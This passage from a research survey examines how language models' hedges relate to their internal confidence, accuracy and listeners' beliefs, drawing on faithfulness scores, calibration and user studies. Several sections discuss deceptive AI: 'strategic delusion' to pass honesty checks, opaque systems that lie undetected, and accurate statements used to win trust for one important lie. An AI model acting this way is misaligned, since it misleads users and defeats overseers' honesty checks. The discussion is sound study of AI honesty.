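The next step is to measure the model's confidence in each claim by sampling consistency, usually with 20 new answers. The claims in longer responses may not correspond from one sample to the next, so Liu and colleagues check each claim against the whole of every new response. A response counts as 1 if it supports the claim, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the judge can't classify it.

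The faithfulness of the response is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert \text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i) \rvert$$

Here $N$ is the number of claims, $\text{dec}(A_i)$ is the decisiveness of claim $A_i$ and $\text{conf}(A_i)$ is its sampling consistency. For the bridge, the values might be:

| Claim | Decisiveness | Sampling consistency | Gap |
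|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is a steel arch | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| It probably opened in 1931 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The average gap is 0.075, so $F$ is 0.925. If the model left out "probably", the decisiveness of the second claim would rise to 1.00, its gap would grow to 0.40 and $F$ would fall to 0.775.

The score penalizes overstatement and understatement equally. If the model said there was only a slight chance that the bridge opened in 1931, with a decisiveness of 0.20, the gap would again be 0.40 and $F$ would again be 0.775. The plain assertion would violate Van Elswyk's positional norm, but the excessive hedge might not, since the norm allows speakers to signal a weaker position than they have. The faithfulness view is stricter because a user also loses information when a model hedges an answer it would give every time.

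### Averaging over confidence levels

A simple average of $F$ over many questions depends heavily on how confident the model is. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, so its $F$ on each answer equals its sampling consistency. Such a model would score 0.9 on an easy set of questions where its average consistency is 0.9.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore also use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort answers into ten bins by sampling consistency, average $F$ within each bin, and then average the ten results with equal weight, so a handful of uncertain answers can count as much as hundreds of confident ones. The model that never hedges scores about 0.95 in the top bin and 0.05 in the bottom one, for an overall cMFG of 0.5. A model that chose at random between expressing total certainty and total doubt would also score 0.5, so Yona, Aharoni and Geva treat that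 score as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence.

However, some wording that has no relation to confidence scores higher. If every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{cMFG} = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

| Wording of every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "Almost certainly" | 0.9 | 0.59 |
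| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "It's a toss-up" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model that added "probably" to everything would have a cMFG of 0.71, even though its hedges wouldn't indicate which answers it was likely to repeat. A cMFG between 0.5 and 0.75 can therefore come from partly faithful hedging or from hedging everything by the same amount. To distinguish the two, we also need to know whether the model's decisiveness rises and falls with its confidence.

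Gani and colleagues also point out that many models use only part of the confidence range, which leaves some bins empty or nearly empty. A perfectly faithful model whose confidence never drops below 0.6 can then score well below 1 because of the empty bins.

### How faithfully models hedge

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested three Gemini models and two GPT models on 932 questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, and 932 questions that people had typed into Google. With no instruction about uncertainty, cMFG ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but the same model scored only 0.53 when the prompt also included worked examples. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and plainly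 stated some that they gave inconsistently.

Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions, including mathematics, science and common sense. Without instructions to hedge, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple instructions for each set of questions, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. Some individual scores were much lower, such as 0.14 for one model on science questions. Wording unrelated to confidence can't score below 0.5 if confidence is spread evenly over the bins, so a score this low suggests either that the model tended to hedge answers it was more confident in or that some bins were nearly empty.

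They then tried what they call metacognitive prompts, which tell a model that it is highly sensitive to its own uncertainty. The most effective version also gave examples of uncertainty phrases. These prompts raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 over no instruction and up to 0.24 over a basic instruction to hedge, with little change in accuracy. In 83% of comparisons, human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those produced with the basic instruction.

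Much of the gain seems to have come from the hedging phrases. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the basic instruction and 0.75 with the full prompt. When Liu and colleagues kept the hedging guidance but removed the description of self-awareness, it still scored 0.68 or 0.69. A model would also score 0.75 by calling every answer a toss-up, so the improvement doesn't show that GPT-4o mini hedged the right answers.

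A later experiment gives some reason for doubt. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) measured the average sampling consistency of the sentences in which a model used each hedge. When they gave four models a metacognitive prompt, the averages for different hedges moved closer together in all four, so the choice of hedge became a weaker guide to whether the model would repeat the answer.

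Liu and Cohan's main experiment addresses an objection to all the results so far. The judge interprets hedges as people do, but a model could give hedges its own meanings and still be faithful if it always used each one at the same level of confidence. Users could then learn what its hedges meant. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They used a hedge's average consistency on one set to predict the consistency of new sentences containing that hedge. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same set but 0.26 on other sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges also had very similar averages, so its choice of hedge conveyed little.

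The order of most models' hedges was fairly stable across question sets, but largely because Liu and Cohan counted unhedged sentences as a category in the ranking. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences and 0.27 without them. A user could learn that a hedged answer is usually less stable than an unhedged one, but would gain much less from learning the difference between "probably" and "likely".

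Yona, Geva and Matias put the usual cMFG of leading models in 2026 at 0.5 to 0.7 and conclude that the models' words are only weakly aligned with their confidence. But a model could reach any score in that range by using the same hedge in every answer, so the range alone doesn't establish even a weak relation.

Methods designed to improve accuracy-based calibration don't reliably improve faithfulness. Liu and colleagues tried three of them on four models and four sets of questions. Two reduced cMFG in every case, to between 0.10 and 0.29. Temperature scaling, which adjusts how sharply a model's probabilities favor its top choices, raised cMFG in half of the 16 cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and accuracy-based calibration are distinct goals, but the temperature scaling results suggest the two don't always conflict.

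### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Yona, Geva and Matias were encouraged by reports that these models express their confidence better than others. Gani and colleagues tested whether the language in the working is faithful, using seven models and five sets of difficult problems in mathematics, science, law and other fields.

They split the model's working into steps, rated how decisive each step was and compared the ratings with three internal signals. The first was a form of token confidence. The second combined token probabilities with hidden states and carried confidence over from earlier steps. For the third, sampling consistency, they restarted the model from the same point in its working ten times and checked how often the continuation was consistent with the original step.

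To avoid empty bins, they also changed the summary score so that it covers only the range of confidence a model uses. The new score is fairer to models with a narrow range, but it has no fixed baseline. For example, a model whose confidence is spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0 would score 0.8 by never hedging. The new scores therefore can't be compared with the earlier range of 0.5 to 0.7.

The results depended on the signal. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.78 against token confidence and 0.66 against sampling consistency, and QwQ-32B averaged 0.76 and 0.67. The correlations differed far more, averaging 0.63 between decisiveness and token confidence across whole chains of working, but only 0.10 between decisiveness and sampling consistency. Gani and colleagues suggest that token confidence does better because it follows the surface wording more closely. The raw token score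 has no upper limit, so they divided it by 8 and capped it at 1 to make it comparable with decisiveness. This scaling affects the size of every gap but should matter much less for the correlations.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, they compared two ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had trained on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the average decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its token confidence rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. Its faithfulness score dropped from 0.80 to 0.60. The trained model wrote more doubts and corrections, but its internal confidence had not fallen. This mismatch may be less serious than an unfaithful final answer, since a phrase such as "wait, maybe not" mid-calculation doesn't commit anyone to a level of confidence in the result.

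Metacognitive prompts, which had raised the scores of ordinary chat models, barely changed faithfulness here, although they often improved accuracy.

These findings complicate the argument from feasibility. As Yona, Geva and Matias correctly say, a model's weights determine its sampling consistency, and anyone with access to the model can estimate it by drawing 20 answers. But a model writing a single reply doesn't have those answers. It has to predict from its current state how consistent they would be, and prompting hasn't made models reliably good at this. Yona, Geva and Matias reply that this is an engineering problem and point to early progress from fine-tuning and from adjusting hidden states directly.

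### Consistency as a habit

A critic can accept all the measurements and still deny that they measure anything like belief. People repeat slogans and song lyrics without believing them, and a model may repeat "1931" because that string was common in its training data. Sampling consistency also depends on settings unrelated to what the model knows. With randomness switched off, a model will normally give the same answer every time and so score 1.0 on everything. The method of drawing answers can matter too. Liu and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable responses instead of sampling them in proportion to their probability, so an unlikely alternative can count as much as a likely one.

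Alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave safely, creates a more serious difficulty. Yona, Geva and Matias note that it tends to concentrate the model's probability on fewer answers and make it overconfident. Suppose a model answers "1931" in 12 of 20 samples before this training and in 19 of 20 afterwards, without having learned anything about the bridge. "I'm 95% sure" would clearly have been an overstatement before the training but is faithful after it. Yona, Geva and Matias regard this loss of information as a problem to solve, and suggest that the model before alignment training often best reflects what it knows. If so, a hedge can match the current model's consistency and still misrepresent the limits of its knowledge.

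They have a reply that doesn't depend on belief. They take "I am confident" to mean that "the model would likely give the same answer if asked again", and "I am uncertain" to mean that it might well give a conflicting one. Users can check this themselves, and it is useful even when nobody knows whether the answer is right. It then matters less whether consistency counts as a credence, because the hedge is a prediction about the model's behavior.

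This makes the hedge easier to verify, but it also changes what the hedge is about. Someone who asks when the bridge opened and hears "probably 1931" will take "probably" to be about the date, but under the proposed meaning it is about what the model would answer if asked again. The two are connected because models tend to repeat right answers more often than wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias cite an average AUROC of 0.79, across 30 combinations of models and tasks, for a measure of how much the meaning of resampled answers varies. Consistency is therefore evidence about the date, but a faithful hedge doesn't convey how strong that evidence is, which the user needs to know.

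A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that a model bases its hedges on its internal state. Yona, Geva and Matias warn that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name. Its hedges would often match its sampling consistency, because models tend to be inconsistent about obscure subjects. Like the words of the historian who gave her true credence by accident, these hedges would be accurate for the wrong reason. Researchers could test for this by changing the internal state while keeping the question the same, and seeing whether the hedge changes. Yona, Geva and Matias mention experiments that insert a concept into a model's hidden states as one possible approach.

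A single number also leaves out the reason for the uncertainty. A model may give conflicting answers because it lacks a fact, the question is ambiguous, or it is uncertain how it is supposed to behave. "I don't recall" and "It depends which bridge you mean" could both match a consistency of 0.5, but only one would give the true reason the answers vary. Yona, Geva and Matias agree that faithful hedging will eventually have to identify the source of the uncertainty.

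### When a faithful model misleads

A faithful model can still lead users into error. The miscalibrated model does this when it faithfully writes "90%" but is right only 60% of the time. The conspiracy model is an extreme case because it faithfully reports its confidence in false claims.

Yona, Geva and Matias accept this limit and say that users will have to learn to interpret expressions of uncertainty. On their view, a confident error of this kind shows a lack of knowledge rather than dishonesty, just as a sincere witness can be wrong.

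That is a reasonable defense of the model's honesty, but their case for its usefulness also depends on calibration. They describe a set of answers in which the model has 60% confidence. A model that avoids all errors must withhold the whole set, while a faithful model can offer every answer with a hedge and keep the 60% that are correct. They note that exactly 60% are correct if the confidence is well calibrated. If only 20% were correct, the hedge would be just as faithful, but most of the benefit would disappear.

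The comparison with doctors depends on the same unstated condition. Patients value a doctor who separates firm diagnoses from hunches because the firm diagnoses usually turn out to be right. If 40% of the firm diagnoses were wrong, patients would have good reason to stop relying on the doctor's confidence, even if they never doubted the doctor's sincerity.

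## The view that stated confidence must match accuracy

Other researchers use reliability as the standard. On their view, a model that writes "90% sure" should be right about 90% of the times it does so, whatever its internal signals are. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) made the founding case for judging AI systems this way. They argued that rules for AI speech should depend on whether a system's statements are true, regardless of what the system believes.

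### Truthful, honest and undeluded systems

Evans and colleagues define three properties, where $S$ is any statement:

$$\text{Truthful}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

$$\text{Honest}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

$$\text{Undeluded}: \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

A truthful system says only what is true, an honest system says only what it believes, and an undeluded system believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. If a system sincerely says that a bridge opened in 1931 when it actually opened in 1933, the system may be honest, but it is neither undeluded nor truthful.

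A silent system with no beliefs has all three properties, so Evans and colleagues also want systems to state truths when asked. They accept that any system that says a lot will sometimes be wrong, so in practice they call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

### Why they don't rely on honesty

An inspector has to know what a system believes to check its honesty. Evans and colleagues doubt that inspectors could find this out for every system. A developer could make a system too opaque to read so that it could lie undetected. Training could also produce such a system unintentionally, if evading the honesty check brought more reward. The disagreement among internal signals over the bridge reply supports their doubt.

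Inspectors could limit certification to the kinds of system they know how to interpret. Evans and colleagues think this would help, but they worry that costly restrictions on design would put developers off. They also expect future products to combine many AI systems without clear boundaries. They compare such a product to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. The spokesperson is honest, but we might still say the company lied. A rule about truth could hold the company responsible without anyone having to find the part that lied.

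Honesty checks could also encourage what they call "strategic delusion". A system rewarded both for stating a certain falsehood and for passing an honesty check can do both by believing the falsehood. Training might instill the belief by accident, or a developer might instill it on purpose and deploy the system where the belief would mislead users most.

Evans and colleagues still see a use for honesty tests. If a system is usually truthful and its output always matches its apparent beliefs, its rare falsehoods are less likely to have been selected to do harm.

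### Negligent falsehoods

Truth is also hard to check, since evaluators often don't know whether a statement is true. The system may have had no way of knowing either. Evans and colleagues therefore propose that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such. Whether a statement counts as negligent depends on the information available to the system, what AI of the time can understand and how strict the field's standards are, but not on why the system made the statement.

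One test for negligence compares a system's statement with what similar systems would say in the same situation. Suppose a system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type. If almost all other sales systems would give a more accurate answer or admit to not knowing, the claim is negligent. Evans and colleagues do not excuse a system for its limited ability, because that would reward companies for deploying weak systems.

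Another test, which compares a model with a panel of benchmark systems, also applies to probabilities. Suppose the benchmark systems assign 1931 a probability of 0.6, while evaluators who have searched the archives assign it 0.2. A model that outputs "40%" is not negligent, because its estimate is closer to the evaluators' figure than the benchmark is. This defense is not available to a model that outputs "90%", since its estimate is further from the evaluators' figure than the benchmark is.

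### Truthfulness and honesty in degrees

The logical definitions treat belief as all or nothing. If belief comes in degrees, they can be extended as follows:

| Property | All-or-nothing belief | Graded belief |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The system says only what it believes | The system states 60% only for claims in which its credence is 0.6 |
| Undeluded | The system believes only what is true | Of the claims in which its credence is 0.6, 60% are true |
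| Truthful | The system says only what is true | Of the claims it states at 60%, 60% are true |

Graded honesty is faithfulness, with credence in place of an internal signal, and graded truthfulness is calibration. A system that is honest and undeluded in these senses is still truthful. However, Evans and colleagues also hold that a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest, and this is less secure for graded belief. Take a group of claims that a system states with confidence $s$. If its average credence in them is $b$ and the share that are true is $a$, then

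$$s - a = (s - b) + (b - a)$$

The truthfulness gap is the sum of the honesty gap and the belief gap, which can cancel each other out. A system that has a credence of 0.9 in its answers but is right 60% of the time could learn to write "60%". Its honesty gap (stated confidence minus credence) would be −0.3 and its belief gap (credence minus accuracy) would be +0.3, so it would be perfectly calibrated while misreporting its credence every time.

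Strategic delusion also has a graded form. If developers reward a system for sounding sure and check only $s - b$, the system can pass the check by becoming surer. Alignment training might have this effect by accident. In the earlier example, the training made "95% sure" a faithful report without teaching the model anything about the bridge. If the model is right about 60% of such questions both before and after training, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy stays at 0.35, so a check against accuracy would still find the problem.

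### Unconfident claims and claims about probability

Evans and colleagues count calibration as part of "broad truthfulness", along with not misleading people and being open about the limits of one's knowledge. They want AI systems to have all these qualities but think the full set is too vague to enforce, so their proposed standard covers only falsehoods. Even under that standard, they say, a claim that is more likely true than not could be unacceptable if its wording suggests far more confidence than it deserves.

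Some questions have no settled answer, such as how minimum wages affect employment. For these, Evans and colleagues suggest treating overconfident answers as negligent and allowing any answer stated with low enough confidence. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

They distinguish unconfident claims from claims about probability. Someone who has weighed all the evidence and concludes that God is "exactly 72% likely to exist" is uncertain whether God exists but very confident in the number. The claim implies that listeners have little reason to look further, and evaluators can fault the number for being too high or too low. An unconfident claim encourages listeners to consult other sources. The distinction resembles Moss's contrast between Eric and Madeleine, who have the same credence about Liem's shirt but very different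 amounts of evidence. "I'm 90% sure" states the speaker's credence but not how well it would survive new evidence.

On this account, making a statement less confident always makes it less likely to count as negligent, so a developer could protect itself by adding caveats to everything. Evans and colleagues expect users' irritation to prevent this. Yona, Aharoni and Geva found that models have so far tended to hedge too little.

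A system might also escape blame by talking about itself. "I think the sun is bright today" is literally about the speaker, and evaluators without reliable access to a system's internal states can check it only indirectly. But users may take it as information about the sun. Evans and colleagues hope users will learn how evaluators judge each type of statement. If users don't, evaluators could treat the sentence as a direct claim that the sun is bright, unless the system has clearly disavowed that reading.

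The same treatment would make "I'm 90% sure it opened in 1931" a claim about the bridge. That conflicts with the proposal by Yona, Geva and Matias that "I am confident" should mean the model would probably repeat its answer. A developer who wanted that meaning would have to make it clear to users.

### Honesty defined as calibration

Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as a better standard than honesty, and keep the two words apart. Later researchers have often used "honesty" for calibration itself. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), "honesty alignment" means a model's ability to recognize the limits of its knowledge and express calibrated confidence. The formal target for a question $q$ is the model's expected accuracy on it, which can be estimated from $k$ sampled answers $r_1, \dots, r_k$:

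$$\text{Confidence}^*(q) = \text{Accuracy}(q) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[r_i \text{ is correct}]$$

Suppose a model answers the bridge question 20 times and says 1931 in 12 of its answers, 1933 in 3 and other years in the rest. Its confidence should be 0.60 if 1931 is correct and 0.15 if 1933 is correct. Sampling consistency for "1931" is 0.60 either way, so the model's answers alone can't determine what confidence it should state. The training method, EliCal, therefore uses some answers that researchers have marked as right or wrong.

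Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, start from a different idea. They describe epistemic honesty as making claims in proportion to one's justification for them. Their measure, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ), uses only what a model says:

$$\text{EHQ} = 0.30\,R + 0.45\,H + 0.25\,C$$

$R$ is the share of questions on which the model hedges or declines to answer. $H$ is the share on which it does not give an unhedged false answer. $C$ is 1 minus the expected calibration error (ECE) on its unhedged answers, calculated from a confidence score it gives in a separate reply.

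They tested 14 models on 3,000 questions chosen to be at or beyond the limit of what a model could know. The questions covered invented people and places, events after the model's training data ended, very obscure facts, and values removed from a document. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

Calibration makes up only a quarter of the EHQ score, so a better-calibrated model can score lower overall. GPT-5.4 mini was better calibrated than Claude 3 Haiku (0.63 against 0.48) but had a much lower EHQ (0.41 against 0.78), because it hedged or declined to answer only 28% of the questions, compared with 86% for Claude 3 Haiku. Marking it down for this is fair on questions about invented people, but less clearly fair on the obscure questions, where the models as a group gave correct, unhedged answers 24% of the time.

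Şenol and colleagues also found that a confidence score can refer to something other than the answer. They told models to report 0 if they had given no substantive answer, but the share of refusals followed by a 0 ranged from 7% to 80% across models. Two Claude models mostly gave values such as 0.95, which Şenol and colleagues think may express confidence in the decision to refuse. Comparing those scores with factual accuracy would be meaningless, so the researchers left them out of $C$.

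### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written statement of the values it wants them to have. As of May 2026, Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, included several requirements that bear on confidence:

| Requirement for Claude | What must match |
|---|---|
| Sincerely assert only what it believes | Statement and belief |
| Have calibrated uncertainty "based on evidence and sound reasoning" | Confidence and evidence |
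| Convey neither more nor less confidence than it has | Stated confidence and the model's own confidence |

The last two come under the heading "Calibrated". Together they resemble the graded versions of being undeluded and honest, except that confidence must match the evidence rather than a record of right answers. A model that met both would state the confidence its evidence supports. If Claude falls short of the first and has a confidence of 0.9 where the evidence supports 0.6, Askell and Carlsmith don't say whether it should state its actual confidence (90%) or the confidence the evidence supports (60%).

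Under the honesty norms, honesty also partly means refusing to deceive oneself, which would rule out strategic delusion. Giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy counts as "epistemic cowardice" and violates the norms, so Claude can't meet them by hedging everything.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the Model Spec, the company's published rules, on October 29, 2026. The revision is organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model is truthful about its uncertainty if what it says matches its own state, but a claim to know something must also be correct, because nobody can know a falsehood. A model that is confidently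 wrong and says it knows the answer has reported its confidence faithfully but has still said something untrue about what it knows.

According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec made "Do not lie" a user-level rule but "Express uncertainty" only a guideline. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that only an explicit instruction from the user overrides a user-level rule, while context alone can override a guideline.

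### Judging a single answer

Calibration is a property of many answers, so one wrong answer can't show that "90%" was the wrong number. Even with a long record, whether a model counts as calibrated depends on which answers we group together. Suppose a model writes "80%" on 50 questions about cathedrals and 50 about small bridges, and gets all the cathedral questions and 30 of the bridge questions right. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, where it is right 80% of the time, but overconfident by 20 points on bridges, where it is right only 60% of the time. The definition of calibration doesn't determine which set we should use to judge an answer about a bridge.

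The honesty-alignment target avoids this by defining accuracy separately for each question. But that accuracy depends on how the model generates answers. With randomness switched off, it is normally either 0 or 1 for a given question. The stated confidence must then also be 0 or 1 to match, and no one could state the correct value without already knowing the truth.

The negligence standard of Evans and colleagues is a better reply. Evaluators can judge a single "90%" without a long record by asking what the information available to the model supported and what similar systems would have said about this bridge. But only clearly wrong probabilities count as negligent, so a model could overstate its confidence by a few points in every answer without breaking the rule. Evans and colleagues therefore recommend testing calibration as well.

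### Hedging everything alike

A model can be calibrated without helping anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, it could attach 60% confidence to every answer and be right 60% of the time. Evans and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which a system gives a probability of 90% to nine statements that are clearly true and one that is clearly false. The system is perfectly calibrated, but listeners will slightly underrate the nine truths and badly overrate the falsehood. Evans and colleagues compare it to a person who is scrupulously accurate in order to win trust for one important lie.

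Defenders of the accuracy view can respond by requiring discrimination too. The system in this example has an AUROC of only 0.5. They can also replace ECE with a proper scoring rule, one under which speakers expect their best score by stating their actual credence. The Brier score is an example. If a speaker with credence $b$ states confidence $c$, the penalty they expect is

$$b(1-c)^2 + (1-b)c^2 = (c-b)^2 + b(1-b)$$

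The last term doesn't depend on what the speaker says, and the squared term is zero only when $c = b$. For a speaker with a credence of 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for saying "60%" and 0.33 for saying "90%". So, at least if the speaker cares only about the score, an evaluator who sees only answers and outcomes can give it a reason to report its credence, which brings the accuracy view closer to its rival.

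The Brier score also rewards discrimination. Suppose one model says "90%" on half its questions and is right on 90% of them, and says "30%" on the other half and is right on 30%. Its overall accuracy is 60% and its average penalty is 0.15. A model with the same accuracy that says "60%" every time is equally well calibrated, but its average penalty is 0.24.

A model can have a good average score and still lie occasionally. If it states a known falsehood with 90% confidence once in 1,000 answers, that adds less than 0.001 to its average Brier score. Evans and colleagues propose searching for a system's worst statements and weighting severe falsehoods more heavily. One option is to score each claim as $(1 - \text{accuracy})^a$, where accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and a larger $a$ puts more weight on the worst claims. Ten claims with an accuracy of 0.9 together count as much as one completely false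 claim when $a = 1$, but only a hundredth as much when $a = 3$.

Poor discrimination isn't always dishonest. If a model cannot tell which of its answers are right, it can do no better than write "60%" each time. A model that can tell but still writes "60%" is withholding information, yet it could get the same score. To distinguish the two, evaluators would need either an internal signal, which the accuracy view was meant to do without, or a comparison with how well similar systems discriminate.

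### Sincere error

If honesty is calibration, a model that faithfully reports a mistaken confidence is dishonest. That is hard to accept, since we don't usually call people liars for being sincerely overconfident. By the same definition, the calibrated imitator that worried Lin, Hilton and Evans would be honest.

Evans and colleagues can answer that a falsehood harms a listener just as much whether or not the speaker believed it. Their standard also allows for some sincere errors. Giving the date as 1931 was not negligent if all the available information pointed to that year, or if no system of the time could have spotted the mistake.

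The view that stated confidence must match accuracy does not excuse a system for being sincerely wrong where similar systems would be right. By this standard, the model trained on conspiracy forums is negligent when it confidently states a falsehood about something similar systems would get right. We judge professionals in much the same way. A doctor who sincerely recommends a treatment that any competent colleague would know to be dangerous is still negligent.

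But nobody would call that doctor a liar. Someone who distinguishes honesty from truthfulness can say that the conspiracy model is honest and that its developer should fix it. Defining honesty as calibration means calling the model dishonest, and leaves no separate word for a model that misreports its accurate confidence.

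## The view that stated confidence must not mislead the listener

A user who reads "1931, probably" sees only the reply, not the model's internal signals or its record on similar questions. They decide whether to print the date or look it up based on how likely the reply makes the date seem. Some researchers therefore judge a hedge by how confident it leaves the listener.

### The case for starting with the listener

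The rival views already depend on how listeners interpret hedges. The faithfulness score, for example, gives "probably" the confidence value that readers would infer from it. If readers determine what a hedge means, it is natural to judge the hedge by what they come to believe.

Answers also convey much of their confidence through cues other than hedges. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal point out in *LACIE* (2024) that models sound sure when they adopt an authoritative tone, add detail or invent a backstory, such as a memory of seeing a film in the theater. We can find out how much confidence these cues convey only by seeing how people respond to them.

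True statements can mislead too. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, retell the story of St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors, not recognizing him, asked where Athanasius was. "Not far away," he said, and rowed past. He believed what he said and it was true, but he meant to deceive them. A model could mislead readers in a similar way by writing "Several guidebooks give 1931" when it has better evidence for 1933.

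A bad hedge does harm when someone acts on it. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who reads a model's clinical note, estimates how likely each diagnosis is and chooses a treatment. If the doctor's estimates are calibrated, the doctor can correctly predict how well each way of choosing treatments would work on average, and pick the best. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the note uses numbers, hedges or a list of rival diagnoses.

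### Two targets for the listener's confidence

Let $r$ be the probability a listener gives a claim after reading the reply. It could have to match either the model's accuracy or its internal signal $c$:

$$\text{Accuracy target}: \Pr(\text{correct} \mid r = p) = p \text{ for every } p$$

$$\text{Internal target}: r_i = c_i \text{ for every claim } i$$

The accuracy target requires the listener, rather than the model, to be calibrated. Under the internal target, the listener must be as confident in each claim as the model is.

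Band and colleagues adopt the accuracy target. They treat a reader as a function that takes a question and the model's text and returns a probability for each possible answer. A model is "linguistically calibrated" for that reader if those probabilities are calibrated. A model may therefore be calibrated for one reader but not another.

Suppose a model gives a large set of opening dates and writes "probably" before each one. Its internal confidence signal is 80% for every date, but only 60% of the dates are right. Ada takes "probably" to mean a 60% chance, and Ben takes it to mean an 80% chance.

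| Reader | Hears "probably" as | Difference from accuracy (0.6) | Difference from internal signal (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Ben | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0 |

Ada is right about how reliable the dates are but underestimates the model's confidence, while Ben is right about the model's confidence but overestimates how reliable the dates are. A reader who took "probably" to mean 0.7, the average of the two values, would be off by 0.1 on both the dates' reliability and the model's confidence.

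Ben's reading can cost him money. Suppose he and Ada are both compiling guidebooks, where printing a correct date without checking saves £3 and printing a wrong one costs £7. Printing without checking pays only if the date is more than 70% likely to be right, so Ada checks and Ben prints. He expects to gain £1 per date (0.8 × £3 − 0.2 × £7) but loses £1 on average (0.6 × £3 − 0.4 × £7). The wording still fully meets the internal target. If the model had written "60%" and both had taken it at face value, both would have checked.

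If the internal signal were calibrated, a reader whose confidence matched it would also meet the accuracy target. That would end the conflict between the targets, but Ada and Ben would still interpret the same word differently.

### What people infer from a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested 301 people in the United States. They put multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and short-answer questions to GPT-4o, and measured each model's confidence from token probabilities or P(True). Each participant read a model's explanations for 40 answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the model's confidence.

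When the models explained their answers in their usual way, people could barely tell the right answers from the wrong ones. People's estimates of whether an answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. People's estimates were also less well calibrated, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated how likely the answers were to be correct.

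In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People's confidence followed the wording but also rose with length, so two replies with the same hedge can leave a listener with different beliefs. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, inspired more confidence than explanations of 24 to 34 words, which inspired more than a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words didn't help people spot errors, since the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare sentences.

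The researchers then selected the estimates people had made from explanations whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. These estimates were better calibrated than those made from ordinary explanations, and they better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. This suggests that matching hedges to an internal signal helps inform listeners, although no participant used a model that consistently hedged this way. The result also can't show which target matters, because the signals themselves tracked accuracy fairly well.

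Better estimates didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who can't find a better one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions.

Hedges also have to be in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged an AI system's turns in a collaborative task. When the experimenters hedged exactly the turns that were wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When they instead hedged according to the system's own uncertainty, 31% of the hedges were on correct turns. Acceptance of those turns fell from 87% to 49%, and acceptance of the errors left unhedged rose from 56% to 62%. The differences in this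 second test were not statistically significant, but they fit the idea that a missing hedge makes an error more believable.

Models' spontaneous hedges are much less precise. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time. A reader who knew only these rates should be 36% sure of a hedged answer and 60% sure of an unhedged one. That reader would be well calibrated but would still struggle to tell which answers were right.

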